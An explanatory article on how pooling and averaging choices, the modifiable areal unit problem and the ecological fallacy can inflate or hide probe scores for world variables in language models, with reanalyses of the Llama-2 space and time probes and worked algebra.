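# How aggregation choices can inflate evidence that model representations encode real-world variables

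## Probes, correlations and units of analysis

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher feeds the network items with a known property, such as cities with known coordinates, records the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and trains a simple predictor to recover the property from those numbers. If the predictor also works on items it wasn't trained on, the researcher usually concludes that the network represents the property. Researchers have drawn this conclusion about the locations of cities, the death years of historical figures and many other real-world quantities.

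The evidence that a model encodes a real-world variable is usually a single score. That score depends partly on the network and partly on which places researchers sample together, whether they average them first, and where they draw the boundaries between groups. Geographers noticed the same problem in census figures as early as 1934 and now call it the modifiable areal unit problem. Their findings apply only partly to probing, because many probing studies don't average anything.

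### Activations, embeddings and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises a token's vector using the tokens before it. The values at a given layer are the model's activations, or hidden states. In Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

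Researchers train probes on two kinds of representation that this literature calls "embeddings". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) studies static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector summarising which other words it tends to appear with. "Sharp" therefore has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) uses the term for the hidden states of a language model, which change with the surrounding text.

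A probe is the simple predictor in the procedure above. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard formal account. A trained model *f* turns an input *x* into an output, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is its representation of *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to some property *z*, while *f* stays unchanged. The probe's score depends on the model and its training data, but also on the kind of probe and the dataset of inputs and labels the researcher assembled for it.

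Most probes for continuous quantities are linear: the prediction is a weighted sum of the activations. The usual way to find the weights is ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

A has one row for each entity (a single item fed to the model and scored, such as a city or a person) and one column for each number in the activation vector. Y holds the known values, with two columns if the target is latitude and longitude, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the squared error on the training entities. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in its training sample. The prediction for a new entity is its activations multiplied by Ŵ.

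### What a score measures

Two statistics dominate the literature. For predictions *p* and true values *y*, the correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where a bar marks an average. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The other statistic, R², is the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

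R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe no better than guessing the average for every entity has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². Researchers compute R² on held-out entities so that a probe can't score well just by memorising the training list. On held-out data, R² is stricter than correlation because predictions that are all 10 degrees too far north can still correlate perfectly with the truth, but their R² will be below 1.

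The denominator of R² is the spread of the true values in whatever sample the researcher chose. If a probe's typical error is 5 degrees of latitude, its R² is 0.96 across places whose latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, but 0 across places where the standard deviation is 5 degrees.

Researchers infer a representation from a good score because the probe is simple. The probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so if it predicts latitude for places it was not trained on, the activations must already contain that information in an accessible form. Belinkov notes that researchers have read high scores as signs of a representation's quality, or of how easily the information can be read or extracted, and low scores as signs that the property is missing or unusable. Neuroscientists reason the same way when they decode brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding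 the Brain*, named this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argued that it is false.

A model need not use every property that a probe can decode. In some experiments that Belinkov reviews, removing a decodable property from a model's representations did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. Barenholtz offers a rival explanation for the geographic results. Places in the same region share vocabulary about language, culture and weather, so a model that had learned only which words go together would still give neighbouring places similar activations. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning, since an R² of 0.6 may reflect only information already available in the input text.

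### The Llama-2 probes for places and dates

Garg and Barenholtz both reanalyse *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, an influential study by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). Gurnee and Tegmark set out to extract a literal map of the world and a timeline from a language model. They assembled six datasets of names, three with coordinates and three with dates. They ran each name through the Llama-2 models, saved the activations on its last token at every layer, and fitted a separate ridge probe for each dataset and layer. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter model at 60% of its depth, on held-out names.

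| Dataset | Entities | Extent | R², linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Whole world | 0.911 |
| United States places | 29,997 | 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | One city | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 1950 to 2020 | 0.885 |
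| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did barely better (0.926 for the world), which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the representation is linear. They concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time "across multiple scales", but acknowledged that a model does not necessarily use a feature that a probe can decode.

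The scores themselves have held up. Barenholtz reproduced the Llama-2 results on the world places and the historical figures. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the world probe on a wide range of other models. They extracted some geographic information even from tiny models, and accuracy rose steadily with model size. Researchers still use such probes as evidence of geographic structure. In November 2026, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* did so with latitude and longitude probes trained on the hidden states of five layers.

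The three spatial scores fall as the area shrinks. The smaller models show the same order, with the 7-billion-parameter version scoring 0.881 for the world, 0.799 for the United States and 0.219 for New York. The square root of 1 − R² roughly gives a probe's typical error as a share of the spread of the true coordinates. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that error is about 30% for the world, 37% for the United States and 80% for New York, where always guessing the middle of the city would give 100%. In kilometres, the New York probe is almost certainly the most accurate of the three, because the city is only tens of kilometres across.

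The fall could have several causes. Gurnee and Tegmark expected New York to score worst because most of its entries, such as schools, churches and public housing, are obscure. Names may also contain fewer clues to location within a city. About a quarter of the world places were listed with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a baseline computed from the text alone can measure how much such clues contribute. Or the activations may mostly encode coarse facts such as a place's country, which help predict its position on a world map but not within New York. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by withholding whole countries when training the probe. The three datasets differ in the type, fame and number of their entities as well as in area, so the three scores cannot show which explanation is right. Dates do not fit the pattern neatly, since songs, films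 and books spanning seventy years score higher than historical figures spanning three thousand.

### Units, scale and zoning

A unit is whatever counts as one data point when someone computes a score. It can be a single entity or a group of entities averaged together. In census work, the units are usually areas whose boundaries someone chose.

*Problems of Scale and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) distinguishes the scale of areas, meaning their number and size, from their zoning, meaning their shapes and boundaries. The scale effect is the change in a statistic from averaging the same data into larger or smaller units. The zoning effect is the change from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of units the same. Together they make up the modifiable areal unit problem, or MAUP. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) traces the name to work by Openshaw and Taylor in 1979.

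An invented example shows both effects. Eight towns lie in two rows of four, one row directly north of the other. From west to east, the true incomes (in arbitrary units) are 3, 5, 5, 7 in the northern row and 1, 3, 3, 5 in the southern row. A probe predicts 1, 3, 3, 5 for the north and 3, 5, 5, 7 for the south. It correctly predicts the rise from west to east but reverses the difference between north and south. We then merge the towns into four pairs in two different ways and average the true and predicted incomes within each pair.

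| Units | Number of units | r | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single towns | 8 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Each northern town averaged with the one below it | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neighbours in the same row averaged | 4 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Every line uses the same towns, probe and predictions. Grouping the eight towns into four pairs changes the correlation from 0.33 to either 1.00 or 0.00, which is the scale effect. The difference between the two pairings is the zoning effect. Pairing north with south gives 1.00 because an overestimate in one town cancels an underestimate in the other. Pairing along the rows gives 0.00 because it preserves the errors and averages away part of what the probe predicted correctly.

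Correlations in real data can change with the unit of analysis. Wong correlated the number of white residents with the number of elderly residents in Washington, D.C., and found 0.2800 across the city's 433 census block groups and 0.3247 across the 188 larger tracts that contain them. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) compared population density with the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote within each state, using units from small towns up to congressional districts. The relationship was generally positive, but its strength varied with the unit. Across congressional districts, the correlation ranged from nearly −1 in Idaho to nearly +1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. The Idaho figure is weak evidence because the state has only two districts and any two points lie on a line. But the correlation also varied widely between states when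 the units were counties, which have long-standing borders.

Mennis and Wong both observe that larger units tend to produce stronger correlations, but this does not always happen. In one of the simulations by Lee and colleagues, a variable was negatively associated with the outcome across individual locations but positively associated with it under most ways of merging those locations.

### Pooling and averaging

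Two operations are easy to confuse here, because people use the word "aggregation" for both.

Pooling combines entities from several groups in one calculation without averaging them, so each entity remains its own data point. If the four western towns in the example are one country and the four eastern towns another, the correlation between predicted and true income is exactly 0 within each country. Over all eight towns it is 0.33, entirely because the eastern towns have higher incomes and higher predictions on average.

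Averaging into units means replacing the members of each group with their mean before computing the score. This reduces the number of data points and hides the variation within each group. It raised the score for the same towns from 0.33 to 1.00, and the geographers' warnings are mainly about this kind of averaging.

Gurnee and Tegmark calculate each headline score by pooling all the places in a dataset. In the world dataset, each place counts once, whichever country it is in, so the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP), in its strict sense, does not affect the score of 0.911. The world, United States and New York scores differ in how wide a range of places they pool. Averaging did not inflate the result, but the effect of pooling still needs to be checked.

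Economic data often involve both averaging within areas and pooling across them. Buckmann and colleagues prompted language models with unfinished sentences about 3,142 American counties and trained ridge probes on the hidden states to estimate statistics such as the unemployment rate. A county's unemployment rate summarises thousands of people within borders drawn for other purposes, and the main score pools counties from all the states. A high correlation therefore supports a claim about counties, but does not by itself support one about the people who live in them or about how well the probe orders the counties of a single state.

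For any such result, we should ask which conclusions still hold when these choices change. The modest conclusion that activations help to place a name on the globe may hold under all of them, but the claim that a model contains a map of New York needs much more evidence. A change in the score does not by itself refute a finding, because some relationships exist at one scale and not at another. Wong reports that, for this reason, some scholars do not regard the MAUP as a problem at all. Averaging can also make a probe look worse, just as the second pairing of the eight towns eliminated a correlation that existed among the towns themselves.

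## Stating which unit the claim is about

The claim that a model "represents income" is incomplete unless it specifies whose income is meant and whose it is compared with. Suppose a probe predicts the average income of several thousand towns in fifty countries, and its score over all the towns is high. A researcher might report that the model represents which countries are richer, that it represents how towns within a country rank by income, or that it uses an income variable when answering questions. The pooled score alone does not show which of these three claims is true.

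The unit of the first claim is the country, so averaging over towns is appropriate. To test the claim, a researcher averages the true and predicted incomes of each country's towns and checks whether the two sets of averages agree. But this test has only fifty data points, one per country, however many towns went into it.

The second claim compares each town with others in its own country. Supporting it requires incomes measured town by town, and either a separate correlation for each country or one correlation computed after subtracting each country's mean from its towns' values. A high pooled score is not enough, since it can come entirely from differences between countries, as it did for the eight towns.

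The third claim is about how the model produces its answers, and no correlation between activations and incomes can establish it. To test it, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the model's answers about income change to match.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how language models handle arithmetic, divides the possible claims more finely. It treats decodability, the geometric shape of a representation, its "ownership" and its causal use as separate questions. Ownership matters most for pooled scores. If a concept is decodable only because the model encodes a related one, the paper calls its shape inherited. The test is to remove the related concepts from the activations and measure whether the evidence for the shape rises. For income, the obvious related concept is location, since a probe might recover a town's income only because the activations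 encode its country.

A researcher can avoid most of this ambiguity by stating the unit in the claim. For the world places in Gurnee and Tegmark's study, a full statement would be "A linear probe on the last token's activations predicts coordinates with an R² of 0.911 across held-out names from a worldwide list of 39,585 places, pooled over countries." This is clumsier than "language models represent space", but it makes clear that the evidence concerns places across the world rather than places within one country or city.

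### Robinson's census correlations

The best-known demonstration that a correlation can depend on the unit of analysis comes from sociology. Many sociologists of the 1920s and 1930s studied voting, crime and birth rates by correlating figures for areas, such as the percentages of different groups in each district. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, argued that they were interested in individuals and used areas only because they had no individual data. He checked whether correlations across areas could substitute for correlations across individuals.

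Robinson used the 1930 United States census, which covered about 97 million people aged ten and over. He correlated illiteracy with race, recorded as Black or white, and with foreign birth. He calculated each correlation across individuals, the 48 states and the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions, such as New England. The state and division correlations are ecological correlations, meaning correlations between group averages or rates.

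| Unit | Illiteracy and being Black | Illiteracy and foreign birth |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| States | 0.773 | −0.526 |
| Divisions | 0.946 | −0.619 |

In Robinson's data, about 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate. Most people in both groups could read, so a person's race was a weak guide to whether they could. But across the nine divisions, the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the illiteracy rate was 0.946. Someone who saw only that correlation would greatly overestimate how closely race and illiteracy were related among individuals.

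The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy changes sign between individuals and states. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the United States, so the individual correlation is positive. But states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. An invented example with two states of 1,000 people each shows how this works.

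| | Immigrants | Illiterate immigrants | Native-born | Illiterate native-born | Overall illiteracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 7 (1%) | 3.7% |
| State B | 50 | 6 (12%) | 950 | 76 (8%) | 8.2% |

Immigrants are more often illiterate than the native-born in each state and in the two combined (10% versus 5%). Yet State A has six times as many immigrants and less than half the illiteracy. The gap between the states mostly reflects the large difference between their native-born populations, and State A would still have less illiteracy if every immigrant there could read.

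Robinson gave a more general reason why the two correlations need not agree. An area's rates depend only on how many residents belong to a group and how many are illiterate, while the individual correlation also depends on how many are both. New England had about 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. The census counted about 4,000 people who were both, but the two totals could have been the same with any number of the Black residents illiterate, from none to all. The same set of area rates is therefore consistent with many different individual correlations.

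Researchers who rechecked the calculations in 2011 found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The corrected state-level correlation for foreign birth is −0.46, which is weaker but still opposite in sign to the individual-level correlation.

### The ecological fallacy and its converse

The ecological fallacy is inferring a relationship among individuals from a correlation among groups, such as concluding from the state figures that immigrants were more literate than other Americans. A probing study would make the same mistake if it showed that predicted and true incomes agree across country averages and then concluded that the model can distinguish a rich town from a poor one in the same country.

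The reverse mistake is the atomistic fallacy. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for researchers who study organisations, defines it as inferring a relationship among groups from an association among individuals. Suppose the northern row of towns in the earlier example is one country and the southern row another. The probe's predictions correlate perfectly with true incomes within each country. But the true average income is 5 in the north and 3 in the south, while the probe predicts an average of 3 for the north and 5 for the south. It would be wrong to infer from the perfect correlations within countries that the model encodes which country is richer.

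If a claim is about countries, a correlation across countries is the right evidence for it. Robinson's objection was to using correlations across groups as substitutes for individual ones. Evidence about individuals is not automatically better than evidence about groups, though *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes how warnings about the ecological fallacy led many epidemiologists to believe that associations among individuals are intrinsically more truthful.

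### A survey test at two levels

Recent studies of "silicon sampling", in which language models simulate survey respondents, show success at one level and failure at another. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) used 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers subjects such as trust, immigration and well-being. Wang drew 685 respondents from each of 30 countries and wrote a short profile of each person from 20 facts, including country, age, education and income. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, then answered every question for each profile, either in the role of that person or by predicting the person's answer.

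Wang scored the answers using two correlations. The first, calculated separately for each question, was between real and simulated country averages across the 30 countries. The second was between real and simulated answers across the respondents within a country.

The models ordered countries moderately well but could barely predict which people within a country held which views. Most of the country-level success came from the country's name. When Qwen received only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation across questions was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone gave the same result. The full profile gave 0.44. Within countries, no combination of model and prompt had a median correlation above 0.028. A regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the respondents' characteristics carried some information about their views.

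Success at one level also did not predict success at the other: across the 30 countries, the two scores had a correlation of −0.21. Switzerland was among the better countries on average answers, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 42 questions, but scored only 0.014 on individual answers. Israel had the highest score on individual answers, 0.077, but its score on average answers was lower than Switzerland's.

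The claim about countries also needs qualifying. Qwen ranked countries in roughly the reverse order on 11 questions, 10 of which had a numerical scale running against the direction of the question. Naming the ends of the scale in words largely corrected this. Averaging the survey results of a country's regional neighbours, without a language model, ranked the countries at least as well as Qwen did (0.55) and came closer to their true averages on 41 of the 42 questions. The evidence supports the claim that the model can put countries in approximate order on many questions, which is much weaker than the claim that it knows what people in each country think.

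Wang tested only the models' outputs, so a probe of their activations might find more. Buckmann and colleagues found that a linear model trained on hidden states often estimated economic statistics substantially better than the language model's text output did, especially for less common statistics. Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B are also far weaker than current models, so results for them may not carry over.

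D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, ran a similar test with four commercial models and European survey questions about attitudes to AI. Some models preserved real differences between countries even though their answers matched individual respondents imperfectly. They conclude that researchers should check a simulated sample for the property they intend to use. A good result on country comparisons is no evidence that the sample can guess one person's missing answer, a task for which it may be useless.

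### Where a validation study chooses its units

Probing studies also make choices of this kind, often in a line of the methods section. A reviewer can look for them at these points:

- Geographic extent. A worldwide sample contains large differences between continents and countries, and a sample from New York City contains none. This may be part of the reason why Gurnee and Tegmark's New York score was so much lower than their world score.
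- The level of the labels. If a researcher labels every town with its country's average income, the labels do not vary within a country. No score computed from them can show that a probe distinguishes between towns in the same country, even if the dataset contains thousands of towns.
- Averaging over tokens, prompts or image tiles. Instead of taking only the last token, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt about a city's latitude and longitude. For a map of cities from Mistral-7B's internal features, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) averaged first over an entity's tokens and then over several prompts. Averaging over prompts reduces the influence of any one wording, but the result may not hold for each prompt separately. With satellite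 images, a single district can cover many tiles, and averaging their embeddings makes the district the unit.
- Grouping before scoring. In one analysis, Chen and colleagues combined cities into countries and compared the distances between countries in the model's activations with the distances on the globe. The average rank correlation was only about 0.2, and it concerns countries, not cities. Researchers also decide which entities to keep together when they separate training data from test data. As Garg notes, Gurnee and Tegmark kept New York locations in the same complex together, and did the same for songs, films and books by the same creator.
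- The summary metric. Wang obtained a correlation of 0.822 by pooling all 1,260 combinations of country and question, but the median for a single question was 0.443. The questions had answer scales of different lengths, so a model could raise the pooled figure just by giving larger numbers on longer scales. Wang reported 0.822 as an example of what not to do.

These choices can also combine. A probe trained on token averages, with national labels and a pooled score, might produce an impressive result without providing any evidence about places within a country. None of the choices is wrong in itself, but the claim should match the combination the researcher used.

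### Testing whether the model uses a representation

Even with the right unit, a good probe score shows only that a researcher can extract the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations while the model is running and observe the effect on its output.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows why this step is necessary. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to recover people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B on sentences ending "was born in 19". A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. They replaced each activation's component along that direction with the component from a person born in another decade. If the model used the direction, the next digit it predicted should have moved towards the second person's decade.

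Emneby and colleagues trained a probe with no penalty on large weights. It fitted the birth years in the training data best, but swapping along its direction had almost no effect. The average squared error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a ridge penalty, the probe fitted the years less closely, but the swap reduced the error to 7.1. The unpenalised probe had relied on directions in which the activations hardly vary and which the model does not appear to use.

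Testing on held-out people would have revealed this probe's weakness, since its error rose sharply on new names. But Emneby and colleagues also studied a small artificial network in which the unpenalised probe decoded held-out data better than the ridge probe and still had no effect on the output. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge probes, which is reassuring, but they chose the penalty strength by predictive accuracy, whereas Emneby and colleagues chose it by how well the intervention worked.

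Editing a model's activations can change its answers about geographic and numerical properties. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited the activations of Llama-2-13B along directions associated with properties such as birth year and longitude. When asked for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year, the unedited model correctly gave 1902. Larger edits produced 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across 100 people, the average rank correlation between edit size and the year in the answer was 0.84, where 1 would mean that larger edits always gave later years. For longitude it was only 0.55. The edits were also not very specific, since moving activations along the birth-year direction shifted answers about year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected because people born later tend to die later, but Heinzerling and Inui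 suggest that some directions may encode numerical size in general.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses location. They gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly. They adjusted the activation at the city's last token, midway through the network, in 80 small steps. Each step moved the probe's estimate of the city's coordinates closer to the truth in one version of the test and further from it in the other.

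Moving the estimate closer to the truth raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving it away reduced accuracy by about 0.50, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates could not help much because the model was already near the limit of its ability. That may be right, but the large drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because eighty steps in a harmful direction could push the activation into a state that never occurs in normal use and disrupt many things besides location.

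A further experiment is less open to this objection. Chen and colleagues adjusted the activations for Tokyo until the probe placed the city near Buenos Aires. They then applied a separate classifier, trained to identify a city's country from the model's final layer. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. We would expect this pattern if later layers used the location information, but the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer.

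Both experiments measured the effect on the model's answers about which country a city is in. At most, they show that information about location helps the model identify countries, not that it uses finer differences, such as the relative positions of two Japanese cities. An intervention also has a unit, which depends on the edits the researcher makes and the answers the researcher scores.

Their results are also averages over chosen cases. Heinzerling and Inui drew their entities from the most prominent tenth in Wikidata, a public database, so the average of 0.55 for longitude may not apply to obscure villages. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations for stated distances with those for the word "near" and averaged the results over 249 British place names. The effect was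 much stronger for most distances of several hundred miles than for short ones, so averaging over all distances would have hidden this difference.

Results can also vary between tasks. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested descriptions of where objects stand and found "in front of" harder to steer than simpler relations such as "left of". *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that editing activations reliably shifted models' answers to spatial problems, but that the features involved overlapped little between problem types.

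For the income example, a researcher could try the kind of swap that Emneby and colleagues used for birth years on two sets of town pairs. The first set would pair towns in rich countries with towns in poor ones, and the second would pair rich and poor towns in the same country. If only the first set of swaps changed the model's answers, the evidence would support the claim that the model uses a country-level income variable, but not one that distinguishes between towns within a country.

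## Calculating how much correlation averaging can create

Averaging towns into countries can raise a probe's score as steeply as aggregation raised Robinson's census correlations. Simple algebra is enough to calculate how much the score will rise and when averaging will lower it instead.

### Splitting a correlation into two parts

Suppose each town has a true income *x* and a predicted income *y*. The gap between a town's income and the overall average has two parts: the gap between its country's average and the overall average, and the gap between the town and its country's average. With x̄ for the overall average and x̄_g for the average of country *g*,

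x − x̄ = (x̄_g − x̄) + (x − x̄_g)

and the same holds for *y*. To find the covariance, we multiply the gaps in *x* and *y* for each town and average the products. Some of these products combine a country's gap with a town's gap, but they add up to zero because the gaps between a country's towns and their own average cancel out. The covariance is therefore the sum of a part from differences between countries and a part from differences within them. Each variance splits in the same way. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

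r = η_x η_y r_B + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) r_W

- r is the entity-level correlation, computed over all the towns without averaging.
- η_x² is the between-group share of the true incomes, meaning the fraction of their variance that lies between countries. It is 1 if all the towns in each country have the same income, and 0 if all the countries have the same average. η_y² is the between-group share of the predictions.
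- r_B is the correlation between the country averages, with each country weighted by its number of towns.
- r_W is the within-group correlation, which remains after we subtract each country's mean from both variables.

The eight towns in the earlier example provide a check. Both ways of pairing them put two-thirds of the variance between pairs, for true and predicted incomes alike. Pairing each northern town with the one below it gives r_B = 1 and r_W = −1, so r = 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Pairing neighbours in the same row gives r_B = 0 and r_W = 1, so r = 0 + 1/3 = 0.33. The entity-level correlation is the same, even though all the agreement is between pairs in the first case and within pairs in the second.

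Robinson published an equivalent equation, solved for r_B. Torres (2020), in *Describing the Pearson 𝑅 distribution of aggregate data*, uses the form above. In the statistical language R, the function waba returns all the terms; it is described in Quantargo's *Covariance Theorem Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation*.

### How 0.20 becomes 0.93

Suppose true and predicted town incomes each have a variance of 1. A country component accounts for 0.2 of this variance. It is the same for every town in a country and identical in the true and predicted incomes. The other 0.8 is variation among towns in the same country, which the probe doesn't capture at all, so within a country its predictions are independent of the true incomes.

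The covariance between true and predicted incomes is 0.2, so the entity-level correlation is 0.20. The within-group correlation is 0.

Averaging 50 towns in each country leaves the variance of the country component at 0.2, because all 50 towns share it. The towns' individual variation mostly cancels, so its variance falls from 0.8 to 0.8/50 = 0.016. Each set of averages therefore has a variance of 0.216, while the covariance is still 0.2, which gives a correlation of 0.2/0.216 ≈ 0.93.

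| Towns per country | Variance of the country averages | Correlation of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.360 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.216 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.96 |

The probe's predictions for individual towns are equally poor on every line. If the shared component makes up a share *s* of each variable's variance and each average covers *n* entities, the correlation of the averages is

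ns / [1 + (n − 1)s]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to calculate how reliable an average of several ratings is.

Bliese, Maltarich and Hendricks (2017), in *Back to Basics with Mixed-Effects Models*, simulated almost the same situation with 100 groups and a shared component of 15%. With ten members per group, the entity-level correlation was 0.147 and the within-group correlation was 0.003. The correlation of the group averages was 0.24 for groups of two, 0.61 for groups of ten and 0.94 for groups of a hundred, close to the formula's values of 0.26, 0.64 and 0.95.

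Because the total variance is 1, the middle column of the table also gives the between-group share of variance (η²) that a researcher would measure at each group size. With two towns per country, η² is 0.6, although the shared component is only 0.2. Snijders (2009) points out in *Introduction to Multilevel Analysis* that group averages differ by chance even when the groups have no systematic differences, so a large η² from very small groups may be weak evidence that the groups differ systematically.

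Averaging also raises R², but by less than it raises the squared correlation. A probe fitted to individual towns would shrink its predictions towards the overall average, because the predictions are mostly unrelated to the true incomes. This shrinking changes R² but not the correlation. In this example, R² would rise from 0.04 across towns to 0.33 across averages of 50, while the squared correlation would reach 0.86. A large gap between the two statistics after averaging suggests that the probe gets the order of the countries right but understates the differences between them.

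Real data can show jumps of this size. *Relationships Between Group Averages and Individual Observations* (Abel and Waugh, 1966) reports correlations between American farm families' total living expenses and several other items, first across 3,985 families and then across 97 county averages.

| Item | Families | County averages |
|---|---|---|
| Value of farm products | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Education spending | 0.43 | 0.50 |
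| Medical spending | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Recreation spending | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Reading spending | −0.11 | 0.82 |

There were about 41 families per county. If the correlation of 0.14 for recreation came entirely from a shared county component, the formula would predict 0.87 for the county averages, close to the actual 0.82. For education it would predict 0.97, far above the actual 0.50, so education spending and total expenses were probably also related among families in the same county. The families and counties were the same for every item, so group size alone does not determine how much averaging raises a correlation. *Aggregation and ecological effects in geographically based data* (Holt, Steel and colleagues, 1996) likewise found, using British census data, that averaging can greatly magnify small effects in individual data.

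### Averaging random groups

Averaging alone does not raise the correlation. If the same towns are assigned to groups of 50 at random, regardless of country, a group's members no longer share a country component, so averaging shrinks that component as much as the rest. The variance of the group averages is 1/50 = 0.020 and their covariance is 0.2/50 = 0.004. The correlation is 0.004/0.020 = 0.20, the same as for single towns. The group size cancels out, so random groups of any size give the same expected result.

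Steel and Holt derived this result for correlations, means, variances and regression coefficients in *Rules for Random Aggregation* (1996). Torres simulated random groupings of fixed sets of scores and found that the average correlation was slightly lower than the entity-level one. The shortfall is about r(1 − r²) / [2(k − 1)] for *k* groups, or 0.005 for a correlation of 0.20 and 20 groups.

The 0.93 therefore depends on grouping together towns that share a signal. Lee, Lee and colleagues simulated the effect of such grouping in *Uncertainty in the effects of the modifiable areal unit problem*, merging a grid of 1,024 squares into larger and larger zones until 16 remained. The variance fell almost to zero for most spatial patterns, but much more slowly for the most strongly clustered one, in which neighbouring squares had similar values. In *Area homogeneity and the Modifiable Areal Unit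 Problem*, Holt, Steel and Tranmer similarly attribute the problem to statistical models that leave out area effects.

A researcher can run this control on any averaged probe result by repeatedly shuffling the entities among groups of the original sizes and recomputing the correlation. If the correlation is 0.93 with the real countries and centres on 0.20 with the shuffled ones, the difference comes from what towns in the same country have in common. This control requires the same weights before and after averaging. If counties are weighted by population in the averages but equally in the original correlation, even random grouping can change the expected correlation.

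Shuffling also shows how unstable a correlation becomes when few units remain. The ranges below are for 1,000 towns with an entity-level correlation of 0.20. They come from Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation that Torres found suitable for random groups of more than eight members.

| Random groups | Expected correlation | Range of about 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of 10 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
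| 20 groups of 50 | 0.20 | −0.27 to 0.59 |
| 5 groups of 200 | 0.20 | −0.83 to 0.92 |

The range for five groups is only rough, but a correlation of 0.9 across five regions could easily be luck, even if each average covers many towns. A correlation of 0.93 across 20 countries is far outside the range for random groups. Steel and Holt also found that unweighted correlations generally vary more than those weighted by group size, so a researcher whose countries contain very different numbers of towns should weight them.

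### When averaging hides a relationship

Now suppose the probe has learned which towns are rich for their country, but nothing about which countries are rich. True and predicted incomes each still have a country component with a variance of 0.2, but the two components are now independent. Within countries, the correlation between true and predicted income is 0.5.

The towns' individual variation contributes a covariance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the entity-level correlation is 0.40. Averaging 50 towns per country shrinks the covariance to 0.4/50 = 0.008, and the variance is again 0.216, so the correlation falls to 0.008/0.216, or about 0.04. A researcher who saw only the country averages would conclude that the probe had failed, although it ranks towns within each country moderately well.

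One formula covers both this case and the earlier one. Let R_B be the correlation between the country components themselves, which the averages would approach if every country had an unlimited number of towns. If the shared component makes up the same share *s* of both variables, the correlation of averages of *n* towns is

[ns R_B + (1 − s) r_W] / [ns + (1 − s)]

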